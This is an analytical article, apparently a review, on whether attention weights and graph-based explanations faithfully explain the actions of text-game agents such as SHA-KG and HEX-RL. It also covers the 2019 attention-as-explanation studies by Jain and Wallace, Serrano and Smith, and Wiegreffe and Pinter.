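Such reversals are uncommon. At 24 of the 30 steps, the same text comes first whether the summary uses the 10, 25 or 50 largest weights or all 100. At two of the other six steps, the only difference is a tie for first when the summary uses the 10 largest. The choice of summary therefore usually changes how large the lead looks but not which text leads.

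### One text in two places

On a first visit to a room, the feedback usually repeats the room description, as it did when KG-A2C climbed the tree. The two texts are identical, word for word, at seven of the logged steps. The paper's summary gives these values:

| Game and step | Room description | Game feedback | Command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zork1, step 2 | 0.930 | 0.070 | south |
| zork1, step 6 | 0.294 | 0.706 | up |
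| zork1, step 7 | 0.061 | 0.939 | take egg |
| zork1, step 12 | 0.041 | 0.954 | east |
| zork1, step 13 | 0.523 | 0.477 | open window |
| zork1, step 15 | 0.000 | 0.992 | west |
| ztuu, step 8 | 0.987 | 0.000 | north |

At step 2 nearly all of the displayed attention is on the description, and at step 15 nearly all of it is on the feedback. A reader would find the same information in both texts, so their content cannot explain the difference. Step 7 is the scene in the tree again, where the room description and the feedback mention the egg in the same sentence. The displayed attention is 0.939 for the feedback, while the bar for the description is almost invisible, so a reader might conclude that the agent learned of the egg from the feedback rather than the description.

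There are legitimate reasons for the network to treat the two copies differently. The separate encoders have learned from different text, since one always receives descriptions of places while the other also receives short replies such as "Taken." They will therefore produce different vectors for the same sentence, and each vector may contain information from earlier steps. The repetition could also be useful to an agent. When the player returns to the forest at step 5, the feedback is only the word "Forest", so a full description in the feedback indicates that the room is new. A high weight on the feedback could reflect the agent's use of that signal.

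But these reasons change what the display means. The weight applies to a vector containing whatever one encoder has learned to extract, not to the sentence printed beside it. When the two texts are identical, the bars don't show which words mattered.

### Zeros beside the words the command needed

In the paper's example, Xu and colleagues point out that the three texts with the highest displayed values all contain "implement", the object in the command. The same test can be applied to the logged steps. It fails at these four:

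| Game and step | Command | Reward | Texts that mention the object | Displayed value | Calculated average weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zork1, step 8 | put egg in egg | 0 | Inventory, last action | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.06, 0.07 |
| ztuu, step 2 | throw brass | 5 | Inventory, feedback, last action | 0.000, 0.000, 0.300 | 0.11, 0.06, 0.31 |
| ztuu, step 5 | throw brass | 0 | Inventory | 0.000 | 0.18 |
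| ztuu, step 11 | throw mask | 8 | Feedback | 0.000 | 0.18 |

At step 2 of "ztuu", the player has just switched off a brass lantern. Throwing the lantern relights it and earns 5 points. The inventory lists the lantern and the feedback reports that it is off, yet both have a displayed attention value of 0.000. The room description, which doesn't mention the lantern, has 0.700.

The mask is a clearer case. A salesman at the souvenir stand leans forward, and the feedback describes him as obviously wearing a mask. None of the other three texts mentions the mask. The agent enters "throw mask" and earns 8 points, the largest reward in the "ztuu" log. The displayed attention values are 0.000 for the feedback and 0.999 for the room description.

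These zeros don't show that the agent ignored the texts. The feedback that mentions the mask has an average weight of about 0.18, which the final softmax turns into 0.000. At step 2 the last action was "turn brass off", so a text with a visible bar supplied the word "brass". The software had also extracted the facts needed, including (mask, in, Souvenir Stand) and (you, have, brass lantern), and the full graph feeds into the decision without any attention weight. The agent may also have learned during training that throwing things is rewarded in this place.

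Each of these readings gives the agent a reasonable basis for its command, but none supports the display as an explanation of that command. If the mask reached the command through the graph, the bars for the four texts would not show its source, and if it came through the feedback, the display did not reveal that the feedback mattered.

Seven of the 30 steps brought a reward, however, and at five of those seven the first-ranked text does mention something the command needed. One example, from "zork1", would have made a persuasive figure. The agent opens a window at step 13. The feedback at step 14, which has a displayed value of 0.962, describes the opening as wide enough to enter. The agent then goes west through the window and earns 10 points.

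The other successes are less impressive. Besides the egg, which both copies of the text mention, they are three steps at the souvenir stand where the agent picks up and drops candy bars. The room description, which lists the candy bars, gets the most attention at these steps. But it gets the most attention at every step from 7 to 15 in "ztuu", whether the agent is walking north, talking to the salesman or throwing his mask, so it will match the command whenever it happens to mention the right object.

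According to the paper's summary, the inventory's attention value does not exceed 0.021 at any of the 30 steps. When the agent takes the egg in "zork1", the inventory changes from "empty-handed" to a list containing the treasure. Its average weight stays at about 0.06, though the next command names the egg twice.

### Sub-graphs with almost equal weights

The second round of attention is supposed to pick out the relevant kind of fact. In "zork1", its weights are almost equal across the four sub-graphs. Their average weights differ most at step 8, where all four lie between 0.249 and 0.251. At step 14, just before the agent enters the house and collects 10 points, each of the nine summaries gives all four sub-graphs a weight of 0.250.

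If the weights are close to 0.25 at each position, the network is simply averaging the four sub-graph vectors. That would not make the sub-graphs useless. The agent could still respond to a change in any of them, because the vectors would change even if the weights did not. It would mean that the weights say nothing about which kind of fact was important. (Larger weights could also balance out across the 50 positions, which the log does not rule out, but they would have to balance almost exactly under all nine summaries.)

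The differences between the sub-graphs are small, and their ranking depends on how the weights are summarized. The log uses the label "history" for the sub-graph of facts not linked to "you". By the sum of the 25 largest weights, this sub-graph ranks first or ties for first at all 15 steps of "zork1". By the sum of all 50, it ranks last or ties for last at 14 of them. Its larger weights are slightly larger than those of the other sub-graphs, and its smaller ones are slightly smaller. Two researchers could therefore cite the same weights, one to report that the agent relies mainly on history in this game and the other to report that it relies on history least.

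In "ztuu" the weights vary more, and the sum again magnifies the differences. These are the values at step 1:

| | Room connections | Objects in the room | Inventory | History |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculated average weight | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Displayed, mean of all 50 | 0.251 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Displayed, sum of the 25 largest | 0.215 | 0.165 | 0.279 | 0.341 |
| Displayed, sum of all 50 | 0.251 | 0.042 | 0.328 | 0.379 |

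On average, the objects in the room get about a sixth less weight than history. In the last row, they get a ninth of history's weight. Someone who saw only that row would say that the agent almost ignored the room's contents when it entered "turn brass off".

### The published example beside the log

The scene in the paper's figure is not among the 30 steps, but the log has a close counterpart. At steps 12 and 13 of "ztuu", the agent enters "lower multi" twice in a row. "Multi" is its word for the same candy bar, the Multi-Implementeers, and each command earns a point. Here are the displayed values from the figure next to those for steps 13 and 14, all described as sums of the 25 largest weights:

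| Input | Figure: "lower implement" | Step 13: "lower multi" | Step 14: "lower gores" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room description | 0.358 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Inventory | 0.131 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Game feedback | 0.273 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Last action | 0.238 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sub-graph: room connections | 0.236 | 0.225 | 0.235 |
| Sub-graph: objects in the room | 0.259 | 0.253 | 0.250 |
| Sub-graph: inventory | 0.254 | 0.234 | 0.238 |
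| Sub-graph: history | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.277 |

The reading of the figure depends on the objects in the room having the highest value among the sub-graphs. At steps 13 and 14, history ranks first instead, yet the agent still picks up and drops a candy bar for a point. When all 50 weights are summed, the objects in the room rank last at both steps. This may also be harmless, since the history sub-graph covers present as well as past facts and so should include the candy bar's location at the souvenir stand. The agent could have found the object in that sub-graph, but then the figure's ranking was not needed to explain the command either.

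The values for the texts differ much more between the figure and the log. In the figure they are fairly even, and the lowest is 0.131. At all 30 logged steps, the lowest value under the same summary is 0.000, and the third-highest never exceeds 0.021. The figure comes from a different moment, in which the player carries other things, and possibly from a different training run, so its weights may have been more even. The figure may also have used a different summary from the one named in its caption. Summing the 10 largest weights gives values in a range similar to the figure's at the souvenir stand, such as 0.353, 0.265, 0.151 and 0.231 at step 12. The log isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. Either way, the figure is a poor guide to what this kind of display normally looks like.

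Steps 13 and 14 have the same four texts and the same newly extracted facts, and their displays are nearly identical. Yet the agent lowers one candy bar, the Multi-Implementeers, at step 13 and another, the Forever Gores, at step 14. The difference may be due to chance, to the score, which had risen from 14 to 15, or to something the encoders carried over. None of these would be visible in the eight displayed values, so the display can't explain why the agent chose one candy bar over the other.

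Xu and colleagues picked the summary that made the most sense to them. They also picked which step to print, and they give no rule for that choice. Picking the step further raises the chance of a sensible-looking example, even if nobody intends to mislead. With 30 steps and nine summaries, the texts in the supplement alone can be displayed in 270 ways, and some would look sensible by chance.

The supplement is the better evidence because it starts at the beginning of each game and runs for a fixed number of steps, including failed commands and unflattering summaries. But it covers only one short stretch of play in each of two games, with every input left unchanged. At step 11 of "ztuu", for example, nobody removed the sentence about the mask from the feedback to see whether the agent would still try to throw it.

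## HEX-RL: an agent that names the facts behind each action

A tall bar for "objects in the room" doesn't show which object the agent responded to. HEX-RL (Hierarchically Explainable Reinforcement Learning), which Peng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2022, gives finer explanations by turning single facts from its graph into sentences. For example, when the agent enters "take egg" in "zork1", the explanation is "egg is interactable". A separate procedure reviews the whole game afterwards and picks out the steps that led to a goal.

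Peng and colleagues present this as an advance on SHA-KG. They say SHA-KG averages attention over large parts of its graph and is "unable to point to specific triples". Whether HEX-RL can do better depends on how it uses attention weights to select triples, which is the least clear part of its design.

### A graph made from answers to questions

HEX-RL, like the earlier agent Q*BERT, builds its graph with a language model instead of the fact-extracting program used in KG-A2C and SHA-KG. The model, ALBERT, has had extra training on questions and answers about text games. At each step, the software gives it questions such as "What is here?" and "What do I have?". Each answer becomes a node and the question supplies the relation, so the answer "egg" to the second question gives the triple (you, have, egg). The software then adds the new facts to the graph from the previous step.

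HEX-RL also has four sub-graphs, but it draws the lines differently from SHA-KG, and each sub-graph has its own template for making sentences:

| Sub-graph | Example of a triple | Sentence from the template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributes of objects | (egg, is, interactable) | egg is interactable |
| Inventory | (player, has, knife) | I have knife |
| Objects in the room | (egg, in, forest) | egg is in forest |
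| Locations and other facts | (forest, north, house) | forest is in the north of house |

The sub-graph of attributes is new. Peng and colleagues define the four sub-graphs as holding what the model extracts from the current state, while the full graph holds everything since the start of the game. By that definition, an object left behind in an earlier room can influence the command through the full graph, but no sentence can mention it. (Their drawing of the agent is less strict. For a scene behind the white house, it includes the places to the north and south, which the printed text does not mention.)

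HEX-RL's two rounds of attention are almost the same as SHA-KG's. The main difference in the equations is that the first query comes from the full graph alone, without the score. As in SHA-KG, the graph can also affect a command in two ways that don't show up in the weights, through the unweighted full graph and through the graph mask.

### From weights on positions to weights on facts

To explain a command, the software ranks the nodes of each sub-graph by attention, keeps the highest few together with their links, and puts the resulting triples through the templates. However, the paper's equations never define an attention weight for a node. In the equations, the network first condenses each sub-graph into one vector, and the second round of attention then assigns a weight to every position in that vector. The explanation procedure starts from a table with a row for each node and adds up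 each row to get one number per node. The paper doesn't explain how to get from the positions to the nodes.

An invented example shows why the step matters. Suppose the sub-graph of room objects contains two nodes, the egg with the vector (4, 0) and the nest with the vector (0, 2), and the network averages them into (2, 1). The second round gives the two positions weights of 0.3 and 0.6. Neither weight belongs to the egg or the nest. We could still calculate that the two nodes contribute equally to the weighted result, since the egg adds 0.3 × 4/2 = 0.6 at the first position and the nest adds 0.6 × 2/2 = 0.6 at the second. But this requires the node vectors and the averaging rule as well as the weights. In a real graph attention network, the contributions would be harder to separate because the egg's vector would already contain some of the nest's.

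Two details make it unclear what the software ranks. Peng and colleagues use the same symbol, *m*, for the number of sub-graphs and for the number of columns they add up. If the columns were the sub-graphs and the softmax ran across them, as in SHA-KG, every node would get a total of 1 and the nodes could not be ranked. They also choose the nodes with the "highest absolute value", although a softmax never produces negative numbers. This suggests that the ranked numbers may not be plain attention weights.

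They could be the weights a graph attention network uses to mix neighbouring nodes, and those weights are further from the decision than the second round is. They could also be products of weights and node vectors, which would be closer to each node's contribution. The two possibilities would support quite different claims about the egg. Peng and colleagues released their code, and tracing this quantity through it would be the first step in working out what the sentences mean.

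A high attention weight on a node also doesn't always identify a single triple. In the drawing of the scene behind the house, the egg is both openable and a treasure, so a high weight on the egg alone doesn't select one of these facts. The sub-graphs help. In the inventory sub-graph, nearly every link has the relation "have", so picking a node settles the triple. In the attributes sub-graph, the triple remains ambiguous unless the attribute's node also ranks highly.

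HEX-RL and SHA-KG therefore differ less than the criticism implies. Xu and colleagues marked the three highest-ranked nodes in each sub-graph of their figure, and someone could have attached the links and run those through templates too. Xu and colleagues also sorted the links by type when they divided the graph, although Peng and colleagues object that SHA-KG makes no use of the relations on the links. Sorting by type is also the only use of relations that HEX-RL's equations and description make explicit. HEX-RL clearly adds a different way of building the graph, a record of attributes, and readable sentences.

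### Good and bad explanations

Peng and colleagues print seven commands with two explanations each. One explanation comes from the graph. The other is a passage from the game's text, which they select by the first round of attention. They regard the graph's explanation as the better one in four cases and as a failure in the other three. Six of the seven are:

| Game and command | Passage from the text (paraphrased) | Sentences from the graph | Verdict |
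| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zork1, take egg | The nest holds a large jewelled egg | egg is interactable | Better |
| zork1, open bottle | A brown sack on the table smells of peppers | I am in the Kitchen now. I have bottle. Bottle is interactable. | Better |
| library, use key | The shelves are nearly bare | I have key. key is interactable. | Better |
| zork1, go up | The path winds through a dim forest | tree is interactable | Failure |
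| library, go west | The door out is to the north | I am in the Rare Books now. | Failure |
| balances, go north | The player carries a cedarwood box | I am in the near Hut now. | Failure |

The key is the most convincing case because the room description doesn't mention it. No passage from that description could have explained the command, but the graph records that the player has the key, which is the kind of information a graph should supply.

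The graph's explanation for the egg command is less convincing. "Egg is interactable" is short and relevant, but it would fit "open egg" or "throw egg" just as well. The passage from the text at least mentions the jewels, which might be a reason to want the egg. Four of the seven explanations from the graph call something "interactable". If the agent can name an object only when its graph contains it, then calling the object interactable is closer to stating a precondition for the command than giving a reason for choosing it.

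The explanation for "open bottle" includes the false statement that the player has the bottle. According to the room description, the bottle is on the kitchen table. A reader who glanced at the three sentences would probably accept them, because they name the right room and object.

Peng and colleagues attribute most failures to one of two causes. In some cases, the software does not extract the kind of fact needed to explain the action. For instance, the grasslands in "balances" have a faint path to the north, but the graph's sentence gives only the player's location. In other cases, the language model extracts a fact incorrectly.

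Both causes concern explanations that look wrong to a person who knows the game. An explanation could also fail by sounding sensible but citing a fact that played no part in the decision, and nobody could find such a case by reading the examples. Conversely, an explanation that looks wrong could be accurate. If the agent had simply learned to go west whenever it was in the rare books room, "I am in the Rare Books now" would accurately explain a pointless command. Peng and colleagues count it as a failure because it doesn't justify going west, but it could still explain why the agent did so.

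The verdicts also depend on how an explanation is presented. The tree in the forest appears again in the paper's opening figure, where "go up" is explained by the player's location and the statement that trees are interactable. This is close to the explanation in the list of failures, but it reads well in the figure, mainly because of an added line stating that the agent needs this action to take the egg.

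### What 40 people preferred

Peng and colleagues tested the single-step explanations on 40 people from a crowdsourcing site, most of them unfamiliar with the games. The participants had to answer questions about a game and play a short demonstration first. Each then read 10 pairs of explanations, drawn at random from a pool of 60 pairs covering "zork1", "library" and "balances". A pair showed one scene and one command with an explanation from the graph and another from the text. Participants chose between them on three questions:

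- Confidence: which explanation makes you more confident that the agent made the right choice?
- Human-likeness: which one expresses more human-like thinking?
- Understandability: which one makes you understand why the agent made the choice?

At least five people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. People preferred the graph's explanations on all three questions, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05). The text-based explanations did slightly better on human-likeness than on the other two questions. People who preferred them found them intuitive and thought the graph's sentences were robotic, but they also found the text-based explanations often incoherent.

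Agreement between raters was "fair", which here means a kappa above 0.2. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each explanation got half of the votes, two people choosing at random would agree 50 per cent of the time, and a kappa of 0.2 would mean that they agreed 60 per cent of the time. Both figures would be somewhat higher if there were a clear favourite. The preference was real, but people often disagreed about individual pairs.

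The answers to the three questions were also correlated. The rank correlation was 0.70 between confidence and understandability, 0.67 between confidence and human-likeness, and 0.89 between human-likeness and understandability. A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations ranked in the same order on both questions. The three results are therefore not independent, and they may largely reflect one overall impression of which explanation reads better.

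This study measures plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The participants saw the scene, the command and the two explanations, but they could not inspect the network or see the effects of changing its inputs. Peng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the graph brings "much greater overall coherence and accuracy". The participants' comments support the claim about coherence, but none of the questions measured accuracy.

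The comparison also changed several things at once. One explanation consisted of short, complete sentences about objects and places, while the other was a passage cut out of a description, so people may have preferred the format. To separate the effect of the format from that of the attention weights, the study would have needed a third group of explanations, made by putting random triples from the same graph through the same templates. An even stronger baseline would be a program that looked up any triple mentioning the object in the command. It would produce "egg is interactable", "I have key" and "Bottle is interactable" without using the network. If people liked its sentences just as much, their preference would not be evidence in favour of attention.

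The text-based baseline is also open to doubt. Peng and colleagues say it doesn't use a knowledge graph, but the attention weights they name come from HEX-RL's own first round, in which the full graph supplies the query. Those weights apply to positions in the vectors of whole texts, so choosing a sentence from a text requires another step that the equations do not contain. For the command "open bottle", the baseline chose a passage about a sack that smells of peppers, which is easy to improve on.

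Explanations score higher on the confidence question when they make people believe the agent chose well, yet HEX-RL averaged 30.2 of 350 points in "zork1" and 10 of 51 in "balances". If an agent often chooses badly, a good explanation should sometimes reduce people's confidence. The study did not check whether confidence rose more for good commands than for bad ones.

### What the design does offer

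Peng and colleagues have a reasonable case for building the agent this way. Each sentence corresponds to a triple that the software has stored and passed to the network. Fixed templates can't add a made-up fact, as a program that writes free text might. A sentence can be false about the game but correct about the agent's graph, which helps developers find errors. If a developer reads "I have bottle" beside a scene with the bottle on the table, the question-answering model has probably made a mistake.

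A named triple also gives an experimenter a specific fact to change. If the explanation for "take egg" is (egg, is, interactable), someone can remove that triple from the sub-graph and the full graph, keep the list of permitted words fixed, and see whether the probability of "take egg" falls. A test for a bar labelled "objects in the room" would be much harder to design. In this respect, HEX-RL's explanations are better hypotheses than SHA-KG's, though Peng and colleagues do not report testing them this way.

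The HEX-RL paper argues that the explanations can be believed without such a test because the agent learns its attention weights while learning to score. The weights must therefore, it argues, reflect the parts of the graph the agent has to focus on to earn rewards. But if the unweighted full graph already contains what a command requires, training does little to make the weights on the sub-graphs informative.

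### Explanations over a whole game

Attention at a single step can't explain an action that helps only later. In "zork1", the player must pick up a lamp early on, for no points, because a dark place much later is impassable without it. HEX-RL's second kind of explanation addresses such cases. The software saves 300 games played by the trained agent, with the text, graph, command, score and predicted future reward at every step. It then uses three filters to look for later steps that might explain an earlier one.

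The first filter counts which steps occur in the same game. Call the step that needs explaining A and a later step B. With C standing for the number of times a step occurs in the saved games, the formula is:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × C(A) / C(B)

Since P(B | A) is itself the number of games with both steps divided by C(A), and assuming that each step occurs at most once per game, this reduces to:

P(A | B) = (games with both A and B) / (games with B)

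The filter keeps B as a possible reason for A if P(A | B) is above 0.5. In the paper's example, A is "take egg" and B is "open egg". The agent had taken the egg in every game where it opened the egg, so P(A | B) = 1, and the filter keeps "open egg" as a possible reason for taking it. To explain how the agent reached a goal, the software works backwards from the goal and searches for the most likely chain of what Peng and colleagues call "causal dependencies".

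However, the count cannot establish such dependencies, because all the saved games come from the same agent and its habits look the same in them as the rules of the game. Suppose the agent took the egg in 120 of the 300 games and opened it in 30 of those. Then P(take egg | open egg) is 30/30, or 1. If the agent also opened the mailbox outside the house at the start of all 300 games, P(open mailbox | open egg) is 30/30 as well, although the mailbox has nothing to do with the egg. Even the result for taking the egg could come from habit, since an agent that always picked up the egg before opening it would produce a probability of 1 whether or not the game allowed players to open it in the nest.

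The count can also miss a real dependency. If two paths lead to a place and the agent takes each in half of its games, both paths get a probability of 0.5 and neither passes the threshold, though the agent needed one of them every time. Peng and colleagues report this kind of failure for the goal of opening the window in "zork1". Because many routes lead to the window, the filter cut the explanation from eight steps to only the last. They say that the player has to pass the north side of the house to get there, but the printed game shows the agent arriving once from a clearing. Passing the north side was apparently not necessary, so the filter may have been right to leave it out.

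Intervening would settle such questions better than counting. With Jericho, an experimenter could return to the moment before the agent takes the egg, block that action, and check whether the agent can still open the egg.

The second filter is CALM, a language model trained on transcripts of people playing text games. The software gives CALM the scene and command at A and the scene at B, and keeps B if the agent's command at B is among CALM's 20 suggestions. This favours steps that a human player would find natural, and Peng and colleagues chose it partly because they hoped it would produce more natural explanations. The filter therefore selects for plausibility, and would tend to remove a step that the agent took for a strange reason.

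The third filter keeps a step if it meets any of four conditions:

- The two commands mention the same thing, as "take egg" and "open egg" do.
- The graphs at the two steps have something in common, such as a lamp.
- The two steps happen in the same place.
- The step brought a reward, or the network predicted an unusually high or low future reward there.

These conditions would probably get rid of the mailbox in many cases, but only because it has little in common with the egg.

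The procedure can give sensible results, as when it reduced a five-step route from the kitchen to the two steps needed to take the egg, climbing the tree and taking it. Its result for an example from "library" is more doubtful. The agent unlocked the door of the rare books room with a key, visited a computer lab, came back, opened the door, went in and took a book. The shortened version starts with opening the door and omits the unlocking, which the remaining steps presumably required.

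Peng and colleagues asked people to rate these explanations from 1 to 5 on five statements. The whole-game versions scored significantly higher than the step-by-step ones on whether people understood the sequence of actions in light of the goal, and about the same on the other four. But participants read the full game with its step-by-step explanations first, so they already knew the story when they rated the shortened whole-game version. One statement was about how confident participants were that they could match the agent's score by following the explanation. This comes close to measuring utility, but participants only gave their opinion and didn't play the game.

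In two further comparisons with 30 participants each, people preferred explanations that had passed through more filters. Adding CALM improved confidence and understandability, and adding the third filter improved all three of the original measures. Peng and colleagues conclude that all three filters are necessary for coherent explanations. That is a fair conclusion about coherence, but the filters could improve coherence by discarding whatever did not fit.

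Even a correct list of dependencies would describe what the game requires, which may differ from why the agent acted. HEX-RL's training does make some connection between the two, because it counts future rewards toward earlier actions, multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. The 5 points for the egg are therefore worth 4.5 when the agent decides to climb the tree, and training can make climbing more likely because the egg follows. "Agent needs this action to take egg" could thus be a fair account of how the agent learned to climb. If picking up a lamp leads to a reward only 50 steps later, the factor is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the reward would barely affect the decision to pick it up, however important the lamp was to the game. Peng and colleagues introduced whole-game explanations for these delayed cases, where the agent is least likely to have learned the action for the reason given.

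### Two sets of scores for SHA-KG

Peng and colleagues also wanted to show that an agent can explain its actions without playing worse. They tested HEX-RL on nine games, with five training runs each, and trained one version with an extra reward for discovering new facts. That version collected an average of 28.2 per cent of the available points, compared with 27.2 per cent for the version without the extra reward. In the same tests, SHA-KG also collected 27.2 per cent, KG-A2C 27.3, Q*BERT 30.8, and an agent without a graph 22.6. HEX-RL with the extra reward had the highest average maximum score, at 35.8 per cent against 34.9 for Q*BERT.

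On these figures, HEX-RL plays about as well as similar agents. The figures for SHA-KG, however, do not match those in its own paper. Both papers cover eight of the games:

| Game | HEX-RL average, with extra reward | SHA-KG average, Peng and colleagues | SHA-KG "maximum", Peng and colleagues | SHA-KG average, Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zork1 | 30.2 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
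| library | 13.8 | 10.0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| detective | 276.9 | 246.1 | 308 | 308.0 |
| balances | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10 | 10.0 |
| pentari | 44.7 | 48.2 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| ztuu | 5.1 | 5 | 25 | 25.2 |
| ludicorp | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| temple | 7.6 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 7.9 |

The largest relative difference is in "ztuu", where SHA-KG averages 5 points in one paper and 25.2 in the other. The last two columns agree, apart from rounding, in seven of the eight games, so the "maximum" scores appear to be the averages that Xu and colleagues had published. That may explain part of the differences between the papers. In the eighth game, "temple", the "maximum" of 6.9 is lower than the average of 7.9, which is impossible if both describe the same runs.

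The lower averages probably come from new training runs. Peng and colleagues trained all their agents for 100,000 steps, while Xu and colleagues used a million. Every agent in the newer comparison averaged about 5 points in "ztuu", including KG-A2C, which had reached 9.2 in its original tests. Shorter training or a difference in the setup could account for this. In SHA-KG's published log, throwing the lantern at the second step earns 5 points, so these agents may have learned little beyond that action.

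Whether HEX-RL outscores SHA-KG depends on which SHA-KG results are used. Over the eight shared games, HEX-RL collected an average of 31.7 per cent of the points. SHA-KG collected 29.8 per cent according to Peng and colleagues and 37.6 per cent according to Xu and colleagues. The first comparison is fairer because only that one gives both agents the same amount of training, but it doesn't show that HEX-RL would keep up after a million steps. The two SHA-KG agents also have very different abilities in "ztuu", so an explanation of one agent's command may not hold for the other.

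### Explanations that the agent needs in order to act

In April 2026, Ammanabrolu's research group, PEARLS Lab, still listed HEX-RL as the only paper on its page about explainable agents. Peng continued to work with Riedl on agents and stories. Their *Story Shaping* (2023) uses stories to teach agents human-like behaviour. Two other 2022 works suggest different ways to close the gap between an explanation and a decision.

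*Learning Two-Step Hybrid Policy for Graph-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Mu et al., 2022) also uses text games with a graph as the input. The agent first chooses a group of actions with similar meanings. A "rule-miner" then reasons over single links in the graph and identifies the decisive ones. Because the agent picks out facts as part of choosing the command, nobody has to translate weights on positions into facts afterwards. The choice of group in the first step would still need a separate explanation.

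In *Explainability via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) trained an agent in a simulated 3D environment to send messages to itself across time. They report that the messages faithfully explain the agent's behaviour and also let people control it. Changing a message also tests whether the agent relies on it, because if the agent then acts differently, the message was affecting what it did.

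## Experiments that replace a trained model's attention weights

The dispute over attention that Xu and colleagues acknowledged began with text classifiers. In 2019, several groups replaced the attention weights in trained classifiers and recorded the effect on the output. They reasoned that if the weights explain a decision, very different weights should produce a different decision. Because these experiments change the weights and not the text, they can show whether a decision needed a particular pattern of weights, but they don't directly show whether the classifier relied on a particular word.

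### Shuffled weights and opposite weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained classifiers on seven two-class tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones and spotting diabetes diagnoses in hospital records. They also tested question answering and logical inference. In their main design, a recurrent network processes the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A softmax then gives each word a single weight, and the output depends only on the weighted sum of the vectors.

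Their first test kept the word vectors fixed and dealt the weights out to the words at random, 100 times for each text. To measure the change in the output they used total variation distance (TVD). For two sets of output probabilities p and p′, it is:

TVD = ½ (|p₁ − p′₁| + |p₂ − p′₂| + …)

With two classes, this is the change in the probability of either class. The classifier gave one scathing film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the word "waste" stood out in the heat map of its attention weights. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace found many texts for which shuffling had a similarly small effect, including some in which one word had a large share of the weight.

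In the second test, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights, a and b, by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set with their average m:

m = (a + b)/2

JSD = ½ Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ bᵢ ln(bᵢ/mᵢ)

JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when the two sets put all their weight on different words. For many texts, the search came close to this maximum. In the film review, it found weights that favoured "was" instead of "waste" and left the output at 0.01.

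The agent in the tree shows how this can happen. Suppose its room description and game feedback contain the same sentence, and that a shared encoder gives them the same vector:

| Input | Vector | Weights A | Weights B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room description | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Game feedback | (1, 2) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Inventory | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | | (0.9, 1.9) | (0.9, 1.9) |

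The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between attention distributions A and B is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45), or about 0.31, but the total variation distance (TVD) between the resulting policies is 0. The description would appear most important in a display of one distribution, and the feedback would appear most important in a display of the other.

A recurrent network can produce similar vectors for different words, because each word's vector also contains information about the words around it. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing was the main problem, and their comparison with an encoder that processes each word separately supports this. They ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient (how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly), then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. For film reviews,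 τ averaged 0.37 with the recurrent network and about 0.65 with the simpler encoder.

The recurrent networks also showed an exception when the classifier found diabetes in a record. Shuffling the weights then changed the output considerably, and the search had trouble finding very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace think that a few telltale words determine the output in these cases. The same might be true of a game command that depends on a single mention of an object.

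### How many weights must go before the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights correctly rank by importance the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. For example, zeroing the first of the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 changes the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum passed to the classifier would shrink to a size that did not occur in training.

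Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. One design resembles a game agent more than Jain and Wallace's does, because its final layer puts weights on whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Removing the highest-weighted sentence usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. In most of the exceptions, the two sentences had similar weights. But neither removal changed the decision for 84.2 to 89.6 per cent of the texts, depending on the dataset. The figure was above 87 per cent even for the Amazon reviews, which average only 4.3 sentences.

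Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to repetition. If several sentences in a question are about sport, any one of them is enough to classify the question. Repeated text in a game could have the same effect.

They then removed weights, starting from the top of the ranking, until the decision flipped. In networks with weights on single words, this often meant removing a large part of the text. Removing weights in an order based on gradients often flipped the decision sooner. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. When Serrano and Smith removed the encoder, decisions flipped much sooner, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's explanation that recurrent encoders spread information across the text before the attention layer receives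 it.

*CVTA* (2026) repeats the zeroing method on a model that forecasts several irregularly measured quantities. The experiment removed the three highest-weighted variables and, for comparison, the three lowest-weighted. Removing the top three made the forecasts substantially worse, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. But Serrano and Smith had already found that high weights tend to matter more than others. Their more critical finding was that another ranking often identified the important inputs better. Comparing the top three with the bottom three can't rule that out for this model.

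### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the question was good but objected to Jain and Wallace's search for opposite weights. A trained network calculates its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead picked new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words, and the new weights had to preserve only one output number, so their success is unsurprising. They had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false, unless somebody claimed that the first was the only one.

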